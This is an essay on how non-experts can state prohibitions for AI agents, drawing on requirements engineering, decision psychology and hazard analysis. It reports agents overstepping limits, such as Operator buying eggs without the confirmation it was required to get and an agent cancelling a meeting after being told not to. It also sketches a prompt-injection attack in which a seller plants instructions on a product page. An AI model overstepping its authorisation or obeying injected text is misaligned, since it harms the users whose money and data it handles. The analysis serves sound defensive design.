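# Helping non-experts say what an AI agent must never do, with misuse cases, premortems and hazard analysis

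## What a request to an agent leaves unsaid

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as sending a message, buying something or deleting a file. People who give it a task describe the result they want but rarely say what must not happen. The agent then has to work out its limits from the wording of the request, what it finds as it works, and any rules its maker built in. Three older fields have methods for getting people to state such limits beforehand: misuse cases in requirements engineering (the branch of software engineering that finds out what a system should do), premortems in decision psychology, and hazard analysis in safety engineering. Professionals devised all three for their own projects, and it is still quite unclear whether they help non-experts with everyday tasks.

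A short request to an agent can leave a lot open. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early agent from OpenAI, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and his logins for grocery delivery services. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at one shop, but the shop had a $20 minimum order, so it moved to Instacart. Fowler walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, he learned from an alert on his phone that Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, fees and a tip.

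Fowler's request did not rule out placing the order. It also did not rule out opening several shops' websites, signing in, filling a basket to see the final price, switching shops, tipping the courier, paying extra for priority delivery or joining Instacart's membership scheme. He did not mind most of this, but he objected to the order and was thankful that Operator had at least declined the membership. He could have covered both by adding "Do not buy anything" and "Do not sign me up for anything" to his request.

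### The terms

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system that takes in information from its surroundings, reasons with some autonomy and acts toward goals a user has set. The agent Operator acted by moving a cursor in a web browser, but many agents act through tool calls. A tool call is one action an agent takes through an outside service, such as a request to a mail service to send an email. The user often sees neither the call nor the tool's technical name. This matters most for non-experts, meaning people with no training in software, security or safety analysis. A parent who lets an agent rearrange the family calendar may be one.

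A prohibition, such as "never place an order", states what the agent must never do or bring about. Requirements engineers call this a negative requirement. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), a test of how agents handle what users leave out, uses the same phrase for agents and gives the example of not deleting files marked as favourites.

A prohibition is a kind of hard constraint, a condition that no acceptable result may violate. A soft constraint is a preference that allows exceptions and trade-offs. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. In an order for eggs, "a dozen" is a hard constraint and "organic if possible" is a soft one. The wording of a constraint is not a reliable sign of which kind it is. Someone who tells an agent never to book a flight before eight in the morning may be happy with a 7:40 flight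 if it saves $300.

Elicitation means drawing out requirements that people have not stated. In its simplest form, it would have meant asking Fowler, before the search began, whether the agent was allowed to place the order itself.

An agent overreaches when it goes beyond the task the user assigned. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment with people from outside the software industry that used two kinds of overreach. Phoning the airport when the task did not request a call is action overreach, and reading someone's bank activity to help with a trip budget is data overreach. An agent would do these things partly because they might help the traveller. Wang and colleagues call much the same thing a boundary violation and found it in 261 of 695 publicly reported incidents, though one cannot tell from such reports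 how often it happens in ordinary use.

### Why prohibitions go unstated

Some prohibitions seem too obvious to mention. *Building in security instead of testing it in*, by the requirements engineers van Deursen and Cannegieter, observes that people naturally say what they want but often fail to come up with what they don't want. It suggests asking clients whether they want a customer to be able to change his own privileges in the system, or a user to change the price by accident. The likely answer is "Of course not!" But nobody had asked or written the requirement down, so the programmer decided, and the choice usually wasn't what the client needed. This observation comes from practice and isn't backed by measurements, but it fits the eggs well. Fowler would certainly have said no if anyone had asked whether he wanted to pay $31 for a dozen, but when a request to an agent leaves such a limit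 out, the agent makes the decision.

Leaving the obvious unsaid is normally sensible. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013), in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, point out that it saves people from spelling everything out, provided both sides share the same understanding of what they skip. A neighbour asked to find cheap eggs knows that this doesn't mean buying them. People who delegate to an agent also leave such things unsaid, but without having checked that the agent shares their understanding.

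The list of unstated exclusions also has no end. "Delete old documents to free up space", one of the requests Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discuss, implicitly excludes active projects and files that have no backup. "Forward the project email thread to the new vendor" implicitly excludes the internal remarks about pricing further down the thread. Each exclusion combines an action with a particular object, recipient or circumstance, and the combinations multiply quickly. The actions available can change too: Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers and notes that agents can discover new tools while they run. Even a patient user who had worked through the whole list could therefore find it longer the next day. Van Deursen and Cannegieter concede that completeness is hard to guarantee even for professionals using their technique.

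A person can avoid writing an endless list of prohibitions by stating what the agent may do and forbidding everything else. "Search only" would have kept the agent from spending Fowler's money. This approach works less well when the task requires a dangerous power. Someone who wants the agent to buy eggs has to permit buying, and then has to say which purchases are allowed.

People also think of many prohibitions only when a case arises. Fowler writes that when he handed over his logins, he did not think about the credit cards saved behind them. He also had no reason to consider the membership offer before it came up. Xu and colleagues call such constraints dynamic because they arise, change or become relevant only during operation, whereas predefined ones exist before the task starts. Memory is also part of the problem. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked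 73 experienced agent users, mostly software and research staff, to recall a failure. Their answers covered only 14 of 23 known types, but when they were later given written scenarios, together they reported all 23.

*Unknown knowns* (2011), a panel paper on requirements, classifies the reasons customers do not pass on what they know. Some withhold it deliberately, which hardly applies to someone instructing their own agent. Others do not realise its value, cannot put it into words, or do not know they hold it. A person who thought a point too obvious to mention only needs to be asked, while one who cannot phrase it needs a draft to correct. Misuse cases and premortems are best suited to people who do not know they hold a view, because these people need a concrete case to react to.

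### Could the agent simply guess?

Interviews would be unnecessary if agents could infer all this themselves, but the evidence on whether they can is mixed so far, and part of it is dated. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter ran 16 models through 205 simulated phone tasks with hidden requirements, and the best model met every requirement in 48.3% of them. Much stronger models have since appeared. The researchers had also excluded every scenario that all their trial models passed, so the figure is a poor guide to how well agents handle the average errand.

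In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the effect of leaving limits unsaid. They gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, with and without a passage stating what the user consented to. One folder contained, among the junk, an old file with the only copy of a company's production passwords. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took out-of-scope actions in 0.0% of runs with the passage and 17.1% without it. Removing the passage raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every model they compared. A product designed to ask before continuing overstepped in at most 4.5% of runs, against 5.4% to 27.7% for three more permissive products, so a good deal also depends on how the maker sets up the agent.

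Writing the limits down made a large difference in that experiment. But no users took part, and the benchmark supplied both the statement of scope and the traps. A person who asks an agent to tidy a real folder does not know to mention the password file.

Agents will probably improve fastest at inferring the "of course not" prohibitions, since nearly everybody shares them and an agent can learn them from other people. Agents are less able to infer prohibitions that depend on one person's circumstances, such as never emailing a particular relative, so the user still has to supply those.

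### Three points at which a prohibition can be lost

A prohibition that would have protected the user can fail in three ways. The user may never think of it, may state it wrongly, or may state it correctly to an agent that does not follow it. Fixing one of these failures does not fix the others. Asking the user better questions does not stop an agent from dropping its instructions, and even perfect enforcement covers only the rules that someone has written.

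A user can easily state a prohibition wrongly. "Don't spend more than $35" sounds careful, but it would have allowed the $31.43 order. The agent may not notice the gap. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents working from incomplete instructions, found that agents comply less when constraints are unclear and seldom ask for clarification about them. It recommends, but did not test, that users separate permission to inspect a report from permission to open the underlying records.

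A well-stated rule can still fail. An agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task its software condenses the earlier part of the record and may drop the rule. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) attributes the danger to leaving out the limits, not to shortening the record itself. An agent can also break a rule, as Operator did. The user never thought to forbid the order, but OpenAI had a rule that the agent must ask for confirmation before any purchase, and it bought the eggs without asking.

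Each method helps with only some of these points. A misuse case is a short account of how someone or something could use a system to cause harm. In a premortem, people assume that a plan has already failed and write down why. Both methods, like software that suggests possible failures, help users find prohibitions they have not thought of. In hazard analysis, people start from outcomes they find unacceptable and work out which states and actions could lead to them. One form of it, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), also helps with wording, because people identify the circumstances in which each action would be unsafe. A standing rule, which the user sets before the agent starts, allows all later actions of a kind, forbids them, or requires the agent to ask first.

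| Where the prohibition is lost | With the eggs | What addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| The user never thinks of it | Fowler forgets that his login brings a saved credit card with it | Misuse cases, premortems, hazard analysis, software that suggests failures, an interview by the agent |
| The user states it wrongly | "Don't spend more than $35" | Hazard analysis in part, translation into a rule a machine can check, an interview that reads the rule back |
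| The agent does not keep it | The user says "don't order" and the agent orders | Standing rules or other checks that software outside the agent enforces |

The bottom row lists no elicitation method. Hazard analysis may predict that an agent will lose a rule, but something else is needed to keep the rule in effect.

### Unauthorised actions and skipped checks

"Don't buy anything" and "don't buy anything until I have seen the total" are different rules, and breaking each one is a different kind of failure. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can read the log of an agent's run and find the step where the agent went wrong without any outside attack. It sorts these faults into five classes, and the definitions of two of them distinguish the two failures above.

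A Goal violation is an action, target or scope that the user did not authorise. A Procedural violation is an action that the user authorised and the system could perform, but that the agent took without a necessary confirmation, check or earlier step. The test is whether the user authorised that class of action. If a user asks for a comparison of three hotels and the agent books one, that is a Goal violation, even if the booking goes through perfectly. If the user asks for a booking and the agent submits it without confirming the final price, date or cancellation terms, the violation is Procedural. Similarly, an agent asked what a transfer of 5,000 yuan would cost commits a Goal violation if it sends the money. An agent told to send the money commits a Procedural violation if it does so without confirming the account, amount and fee.

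When a single step fits both descriptions, annotators assign the Goal label. Operator's purchase of eggs for Fowler would therefore count as a Goal violation, since he asked for a search. If he had asked Operator to buy the cheapest eggs it could find, ordering them before showing him the $31.43 total would have been a Procedural violation.

The Goal violation label also covers breaking a prohibition that the user stated. In one of the benchmark's logs, the user agrees to cancel a team meeting, then notices that an outside partner is attending and says not to cancel, but the agent cancels anyway. The main label therefore does not show whether the user left the limit unstated or the agent ignored it. The finer labels distinguish breaking an explicit limit from doing something more consequential than the user requested, such as buying when asked to compare.

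A user who fears a Goal violation needs to write "never do this", while one who fears a Procedural violation needs to write "never do this before that". The second kind of rule is easier to forget, because the user has already approved the action and may feel that the matter is settled. Procedural violations are also hard to catch afterwards. When GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken, searched the benchmark's logs, it missed 48.3% of these violations and labelled another 16.4% as Goal violations. Most of the logs are synthetic, so they don't measure how often working agents skip a check, but a user who leaves a check unstated should not count on a second model to notice that the agent skipped it.

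## What people forget when they list goals or failures unaided

The quickest way to collect prohibitions is to ask the user to write them down. Misuse cases and premortems take longer, so they are only worth using if they bring out something that a plain list misses. The classic experiments on unaided lists predate today's agents, and none had people list prohibitions. In one set, people judged how much a list of possible failures left out, and in another, they listed what they wanted from a decision.

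### A car that will not start

A fault tree sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), tested whether people notice when some of the branches are missing. They gave college students a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. The full tree, which 93 students saw, had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Each listed specific causes, such as lights left on. There was also a seventh branch for "all other problems", and the researchers warned the students that the named branches probably did not cover everything. The students imagined 100 trips delayed because the car would not start and estimated how many delays each branch caused.

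Two smaller groups saw trees from which the researchers had cut the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Students who noticed the gap should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". The group with the full tree had attributed 39.0 of every 100 failures to those three causes and 7.8 to other problems, so "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that it rose only to 14.0. The students assigned the rest to the remaining branches, and the battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4 to 43.2.

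| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "All other problems" on the full tree | Where it should have risen to | Where it rose to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 |

A second study repeated the result. It also found that people who saw a pruned tree, which listed fewer dangers, thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start.

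The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved 15.5 of the 38.1 points they should have moved, or about 41%. Students with the same pruned tree moved about 16%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which slightly understates the difference. Sixteen mechanics are too few to settle the matter, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of experts and laymen, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully. A non-expert reading a list of what an agent might do wrong is probably closer to the students.

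Why people adjust so little is still debated. Slovic and colleagues attribute it to availability, the tendency to judge something likely if examples come easily to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two other explanations, ambiguity and credibility. Ambiguity means that people may assign causes from a deleted branch to a vaguely named one that remains. Credibility means that people may trust whoever drew the tree to have named the important causes. They found that availability was the general problem and that ambiguity added to it, but that credibility did not explain the effect.

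Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest instead that people start by giving every listed branch an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. An equal share is 14.3% with seven branches and 25% with four, so pruning alone would raise the starting point for "all other problems" by 10.7 points. The students' increases were 6.2 and 14.9 points, which is at least compatible with this account. If Fox and Clemen are right, the experiment partly measured how people divide 100 points among branches, and is weaker evidence of what they had forgotten.

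Either way, if an agent shows a user a form with headings for money, messages and files, followed by "anything else", the user is in much the same position as a student with a pruned tree. If the user leaves the last box empty, that is weak evidence that nothing belongs in it.

### Objectives that people recognised but had not listed

*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) deals more directly with unstated wishes, because it asked people to write lists. An objective here is anything a person wants to achieve by making a decision, such as limiting the cost of a holiday. Each participant, an MBA student, first listed every objective that mattered in a decision they were making or had recently made. They then read a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones and matched these to their own entries. A ticked objective that matched nothing they had written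 counted as an omission.

In the third study, 28 students looking for a summer internship had a week to think. The researchers sent them a reminder after about three days and encouraged them to consult other people. The students later ticked 14.8 objectives on average but had thought of only 6.8 of those unaided, omitting about 53%. In the two earlier studies, students who had already chosen a business school omitted about 56% (62 students) and 54% (70 students).

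The internship students rated the objectives they had missed as almost as important as those they had listed, with averages of 6.8 and 7.4 on a scale from 1 to 9. In the second study, students ranked their top ten objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones were their own. 35% of them ranked first an objective they had not written down.

Lack of effort does not explain these omissions well. In the first study, students who wrote short lists did not recognise more omissions afterwards than students who wrote long ones. A more serious objection is that people tend to tick items when shown a long list, and may adopt an objective only when they see it. Bond and colleagues reply that the participants were anonymous and would probably not have given high ratings to objectives they had ticked just to look good. The internship students also left about half of the 29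 items unticked.

To check that the students were paying attention, the researchers added an extra objective, mentoring other employees, to the ratings, and it scored only 2.9. But the students never had the chance to tick it, so the low score doesn't show how readily they would have ticked something irrelevant. Unlike irrelevant ticks, generous matching makes a student's original list look more complete than it was. One student, for example, counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for "helps me make good networking contacts".

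Experienced managers also left a lot out. Keeney interviewed 12 executives at Seagate, a maker of disc drives, about the aims of its new software company. Each interview lasted about an hour and included prompts about customers, shareholders and other groups. The executives could correct a written draft afterwards. Their combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%. The group agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted, but nobody ticked the items one by one, so the 36% isn't quite comparable with the students' figures.

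People seem to miss options as well as objectives. In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, Siebert and Keeney (2015) found that decision makers identified less than half of their alternatives when the full set was not obvious. Keeney co-wrote both papers, so this is not an independent replication.

### Recalling and recognising

A person recalling an objective has to produce it with nothing on the page to suggest it, while a person recognising one only has to compare a listed item with what they care about. Memory also tends to work in clusters, so one objective brings related ones to mind but may not lead to a different group. Someone who wants cheap eggs might think of the price, the delivery fee and the tip without thinking of the credit card saved in the account.

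In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) looked for such clusters in their earlier data. They sorted each master list into four categories and ranked them for each person by how many objectives that person had listed unaided. In the first study, students listed an average of 2.60 objectives in their best category, compared with 1.84 expected from an even spread, and 0.58 in their worst, compared with 1.36 expected. Some of this gap would appear by chance, because the researchers ranked the categories by the same counts they were comparing.

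After students listed their objectives for buying a poster and saw what they had missed, the researchers asked them why. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49% said they had thought too narrowly, 36% said they had not thought hard enough, and only 6% said they could not put their objectives into words. People are not always good judges of why they forgot something, but if these students were right, most of them needed a cue more than help with phrasing.

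The agent users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed showed a similar gap between recall and recognition.

### Which prompts helped

The 2010 paper's largest experiment compared ways of getting people to continue a list they thought was finished. First, 295 students in an MBA class on decision making listed their objectives for choosing an internship, an average of 6.39 each. Each student then received one of six requests. One was simply to review the list and add anything they had missed. The other five began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt, that the missing ones matter just as much, and that most people can find more without much extra effort.

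| Request | Average number of objectives added | Share of students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| Warning, then add any more under four category headings | 3.56 | 81.4% |

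The warning made by far the biggest difference. Students given higher targets listed more objectives, although those asked for nine produced only about half that many. They rated the added objectives about as important as their original ones, with averages of 7.23 and 7.28. Category headings added little once people had read the warning, and the difference between 3.56 and 2.77 could be due to chance.

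Headings did no better when people had them from the start. In another experiment, 158 students had one attempt to list their objectives for choosing a business school. Those given headings such as "personal costs" listed 12.7 objectives on average, while those given a blank page listed 9.2. But both groups later recognised an average of 7.9 objectives they had missed, which suggests that the headings made people more specific without making their lists more complete. Headings looked more useful in a study of 20 doctoral students, who used them to extend a list they had already written. That study had no comparison group, so part of the gain may have come from the second attempt.

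Examples worked less well than headings. Students who saw four sample objectives wrote no more of their own than students who started with a blank page, and later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives they had left out. Memory researchers call this effect part-list cueing, in which seeing some items from a set can make the others harder to recall. But three of the four samples concerned reputation or ranking, so a more varied set might have done less harm.

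Bond and colleagues recommend that people first write a list alone, then try to double it, and only then consult a ready-made list. An agent could likewise ask for the user's own prohibitions before suggesting any. It should also avoid relying on "Is there anything else I shouldn't do?", because only one student in five acted on a similar request.

### How far this applies to prohibitions

Objectives and prohibitions overlap. One entry on the internship list was that the company sponsors work visas. Some foreign students would treat that as a hard constraint and could restate it as "never accept an offer from a company that doesn't sponsor visas". We can therefore reasonably expect people to recognise more prohibitions than they can recall, and to think a tidy list is more complete than it is. But the figure of roughly half depends on what the researchers put on their master lists, so it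 is not an estimate of the share of prohibitions that a typical user forgets.

A master list is also much harder to write for an agent. Thirty items cover the choice of an internship fairly well, because thousands of students make that choice every year and want similar things. What an agent must never do with a family's calendar depends on whose appointments are in it and which tools the agent can use. Any person or program that writes the list will leave things out, and the fault-tree results suggest that users will not add what is missing.

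Unlike a student who ticks 15 objectives and gives nothing up, a user who ticks 15 prohibitions may leave the agent unable to finish the job. Setting a target of nine more prohibitions could easily produce rules that block harmless steps. The number of prohibitions people find is therefore a poor measure of whether a method helped them, unless someone also checks which rules they would keep after seeing the consequences.

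Neither of the papers on objectives tested whether longer lists led to better decisions, and Bond and colleagues acknowledge this about the first. The participants were also unusual, being mostly business students, some of them in a course on making decisions, who were making choices about their own careers. People asking an agent to buy eggs will not spend a week on the list, so they may well leave out more than the participants did.

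## Misuse cases and how beginners did with them

Students who left objectives off their lists often said they had thought too narrowly. A misuse case widens the search by giving people a character to think about, such as a thief, a rival or a careless colleague. They ask what this character could do with the system, then state that it must not happen. Beginners have tried misuse cases and related methods in a series of experiments since 2007, though most of these beginners were computing students.

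### From abuse cases to misuse cases

Software teams often write use cases to describe what a system should do. A use case is a short account of someone using the system to get something done, such as a customer ordering goods. Use cases usually leave out what must not happen. In 1999, John McDermott and Chris Fox proposed a counterpart, the abuse case, which describes an interaction that harms the system, one of its users or someone else with a stake in it. They drew these interactions separately from ordinary use.

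The misuse case followed in 2000, according to its inventors, Sindre and Opdahl, in *Misuse Cases for Identifying System Dependability Threats* (2008). Misuse case diagrams show use and misuse together. In *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, Sindre and Opdahl define a misuse case as a complete sequence of actions that causes a loss to an organisation or to a particular person with a stake in the system. Whoever carries it out is called the misuser.

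Their example is an online shop. Customers register, browse the catalogue and order goods, while a crook tries to flood the system, steal card details and obtain a password. The crook can flood the system just by registering over and over, using the same function as ordinary customers. A shopping agent has the same weakness, because it pays for wanted and unwanted purchases with the same function.

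The written description of a misuse case matters more than the diagram. Sindre and Opdahl's template has fields for the steps the misuser takes, the conditions that make the misuse possible, the worst outcome, and the outcome the system must guarantee. In the password example, the crook wants the account of the shop's operator, who has special powers over the system. The worst outcome is that the crook keeps these powers indefinitely, and the guarantee is that the crook never gets them. That guarantee is a prohibition, and the conditions can suggest others. For instance, the theft depends on the operator being able to log on over the network, so the shop could forbid that.

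The guarantee does not mention encryption or password rules. Sindre and Opdahl treat what a customer does not want to happen as a requirement, and how to prevent it as a later design decision. This suits non-experts, who may be sure that nobody else should get into their account but have no idea how to keep people out. The template is long, but a name and a brief description are enough to begin with.

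### Five steps and two relations

In 2005, the two researchers arranged the work in five steps:

1. List the assets, meaning whatever is worth protecting.
2. Set a security goal for each asset, such as keeping card numbers private.
3. Look for threats to each goal by asking who might cause harm and how, and write them up as misuse cases.
4. Estimate the risk of each threat from its likelihood and the damage it would do.
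5. Write requirements that deal with the threats worth countering.

A misuse case "threatens" a use case, and another use case "mitigates" the misuse case. In *Misuse Cases*, Alexander (2003) uses the example of a car. Stealing the car threatens driving it, and locking the car mitigates the theft. The thief may respond by breaking the lock and shorting the ignition, so the designers add a lock on the transmission. The two sides take turns until the remaining threat no longer justifies the cost of another countermeasure. Sindre and Opdahl originally used the relations "prevents" and "detects" but later adopted the weaker "mitigates". Few countermeasures remove a threat entirely, and Alexander calls neutralising every threat wishful thinking.

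Alexander also extended the method to misusers that are not human, such as weather that makes a car skid or a design error that crashes a program, and to people who mean no harm, such as a novice operator confused by the interface. Alexander suggests treating the weather as though it intended the car to skid, because people are good at reasoning about intentions and can use that skill on hazards.

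He recommends asking "Who might want this to go wrong?" and then what that person could do about it. He thinks this is sometimes more powerful than asking at each step whether anything could go wrong. He argues for this but doesn't measure it, though it fits the internship students' weak response when they were simply asked to review their lists. With an agent, many of the people who could spoil a task don't want to, so a user should also ask who could make it go wrong unintentionally.

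Some prohibitions can be written without imagining a misuser. Alexander concedes that scenarios are a poor way to write limits such as a maximum unit cost of $250, which can be stated directly in a few words.

### Starting from a goal instead

In obstacle analysis, people start from a goal, assume that it has failed and ask what could have caused the failure. Axel van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier developed it for KAOS, a method in which analysts derive a system's requirements from its goals. An obstacle O to a goal G has to meet two conditions, where Dom stands for the known facts about the setting, or domain:

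- O, Dom ⊨ ¬G. The obstacle and the domain facts together imply that the goal fails.
- O, Dom ⊭ false. The obstacle does not contradict the domain facts, so it could actually happen.

Suppose a family has this goal for its shopping agent: "Whenever our card pays for an item, one of us has approved that item." The negation is "At some point our card pays for an item that none of us has approved", and the family asks what could cause that. One domain fact is that the shop charges the card for everything in the basket when the agent places an order, so placing an order while the basket holds an unapproved item defeats the goal. Nothing in the shop's system prevents such an order, so this obstacle meets both conditions. If the shop held back every item until a parent had approved it, the obstacle would contradict the domain facts and the family could cross it off.

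Putting "never" in front of the obstacle gives a candidate prohibition: "Never place an order while the basket holds an item that none of us has approved." This works because the agent places the order. The goal would also fail if the shop replaced a sold-out item after the agent ordered. The agent cannot obey a rule about what the shop does, so the family has to find which of the agent's actions allows the swap. The rule might then be "Never place an order with substitutions switched on."

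A candidate can be too strict. Van Lamsweerde and Letier point out that people's first statements of their goals are often too ideal, and they describe several responses to an obstacle besides forbidding it. The family could weaken the goal by exempting items under $5, or put up with the obstacle and limit the damage by using only shops that accept returns.

A list of obstacles is complete if the domain facts guarantee the goal when none of the obstacles occurs: ¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom ⊨ G. An engineer with a formal model can try to prove this, but a family can't because it doesn't know all the relevant facts about the shop.

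Van Lamsweerde later added anti-goals, which are an attacker's goals. Emptying the family's bank account is a thief's anti-goal. A child who leaves a toy in the basket also creates an obstacle, but doesn't intend to.

### Three misusers of a shopping agent

The family asks its agent to "order a new water filter for the fridge, same as last time". The agent can search shops, read product pages, add items to the family's shared basket and pay with a saved card. The assets are the card details, the family's money and the filter. The family wants to keep the card details private, pay only for what it asked for, and receive the filter at home.

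A dishonest seller tries to steal the card details by adding a sentence to the product page telling shopping agents that they must pay for this filter on a separate page, which the seller controls. The agent receives both the product page and the family's request as text, so it may treat the planted sentence as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The family cannot forbid the agent from reading pages or paying, because it needs to do both to shop. The attack may be unlikely on any single errand, but the loss could be large, so the family writes a rule: "Never enter our card details anywhere except at the checkout of a shop we have named."

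A careless household member can put the family's money at risk. A teenager puts headphones in the shared basket and forgets about them. The following week, the agent adds the filter and pays for everything. The rule to prevent this is "Never check out with an item in the basket that is not part of the current request." But the agent will then also refuse to check out when someone has deliberately left dishwasher tablets in the basket. The family may prefer the agent to ask in such cases.

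The agent itself threatens the delivery when it misreads a request and acts on it. The family's last filter was a present for a grandmother, and the shop sent it to her flat. The family now asks for the "same as last time", meaning the same model, but the agent repeats the whole order, including her address. The rule is therefore "Never send an order to any address but ours unless the request names that address."

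In this last case, the agent is both the system and the misuser. The closest equivalent in the notation is the insider. *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* (Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of the notation that includes insiders, meaning trusted users who could do harm intentionally or by accident. An agent with a saved card is trusted in much the same way.

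The misreading is probably the hardest of the three for a family to think of. Most people have heard of dishonest sellers and have lived with careless relatives. But people who have just written a sentence know what they meant by it, so they may not notice that it has another meaning. An agent that proposes misuse cases itself could help most here.

Rules that are too strict can also do harm. In Alexander's example of a web portal, tight security frustrates lawful users until they look for another service. His diagrams mark such clashes with two more relations, "aggravates" and "conflicts with". A family is likely to switch the rules off if its agent refuses half of its orders, so the family should test each rule on a few purchases it would have wanted.

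### Misuse cases against failure tables and diagrams

*An Experimental Comparison of System Diagrams and Textual Use Cases* (Stålhane and Sindre, 2014) continues a series of experiments on what helps people find hazards. The series began in 2007 by comparing misuse cases with failure mode and effect analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, engineers record how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. In that experiment, 42 third-year software engineering students looked for possible failures in one use case of a commercial system for electronic patient records.

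On average, the students who used misuse cases identified more user-related failures than the students who used FMEA. They also rated their method easier to use and were more inclined to use it in future. *Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases*, a 2005 master's thesis, describes how one professional software development team tried the method in workshops. It concludes that the method was easy to learn and gave good results for the time it took, though one team's experience is weak evidence.

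In 2008, the two researchers found that written misuse cases did better than use case diagrams, probably because the text lists each step and readers can ask how it might go wrong, while the diagram only names the activity. In 2010, they and a colleague compared written use cases with sequence diagrams, which show the messages that pass between the parts of a system. The text was better for hazards in operating the system, such as user errors, and the diagrams were better for hazards inside it.

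The 2014 experiment is closer to the situation of ordinary users because its participants were non-experts looking for hazards in a simple control system. System diagrams were better for finding hazards in peripheral equipment, and written use cases were as good or better for all other hazards. Stålhane and Sindre add that the way information comes into focus may lead people to notice some hazards and miss others. If an agent shows its plan as a list of steps, the user will probably notice problems in those steps but could easily overlook a saved card that no step mentions, a mistake much like the one made by the students with the pruned fault trees.

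Participants in these experiments received a description of the system. Someone who asks an agent to do their shopping has no such description unless the agent writes one, and may not know which tools the agent can use. The experiments therefore support showing people a written plan and asking what could go wrong in it, but they are not evidence that people can do the same from a one-line request.

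Sindre helped invent the misuse case and co-wrote the experiments comparing it with attack trees and bow-tie diagrams. Independent replications would be more convincing, although he did publish results in which misuse cases came second.

### Attack trees found more threats

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and divides it into smaller steps. At each split, the attacker needs either one of the branches or all of them. For example, a thief who wants to spend a family's money could either steal the card number or get the agent to place an order. The second option works only if the agent has access to the card and the thief has a way to slip it an instruction.

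In 2009, Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees and misuse cases with students. According to Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability*, the study had 63 participants and found that attack trees were more effective, but that people had similar opinions of the two techniques. Karpati, Redda and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplace. Attack trees again tended to help people identify more threats, while misuse cases tended to bring out threats from earlier stages of development, so Karpati and colleagues recommend using both.

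Finding more threats does not necessarily lead to more or better prohibitions. Attack trees lead people to split one attack into several variants, which a single rule may cover. For example, "Never enter our card details anywhere except at the checkout of a shop we have named" covers a planted sentence, a fake discount page and a forged delivery notice. Attack trees also need an attacker, so they are less suited to finding problems without one, such as the forgotten headphones or the grandmother's address.

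### Graduate students against three experts

A bow-tie diagram has one unwanted event in the middle. The threats that could cause it are on the left, with preventive barriers between them and the event. The consequences are on the right, with reactive barriers that limit the damage after the event happens. A household worried about unwanted purchases might add a spending limit on the left and the ability to return goods on the right.

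Meland and colleagues asked graduate computer science students in a secure software course to draw bow-tie diagrams about cheating in a digital exam. The students had attended several security lectures but had little experience of threat modelling and none of bow-ties. After an introduction with worked examples, about 30 of them produced 13 diagrams in about half an hour, mostly in groups of two or three. Three security experts worked alone on the same task for about an hour each.

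The researchers compared this with a similar exercise on misuse cases for a web shop selling digital goods. About 62 students from three earlier years of the course had worked in pairs and produced 31 models, and the same three experts made one each. Everyone started from a sheet that already showed the customer, the shop's functions and an unspecified attacker.

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
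| **Bow-ties, digital exam** | 3 diagrams | 13 diagrams |
| Different threats, all diagrams together | 12 | 14 |
| Threats per diagram | 6 | 3.8 |
| Preventive barriers per diagram | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Reactive barriers per diagram | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Misuse cases, web shop** | 3 models | 31 models |
| Different misuses, all models together | 18 | 48 |
| Misuses per model | 9 | 8.1 |
| Weak points per model | 6.7 | 0.3 |
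| Countermeasures per model | 8.7 | 1.2 |

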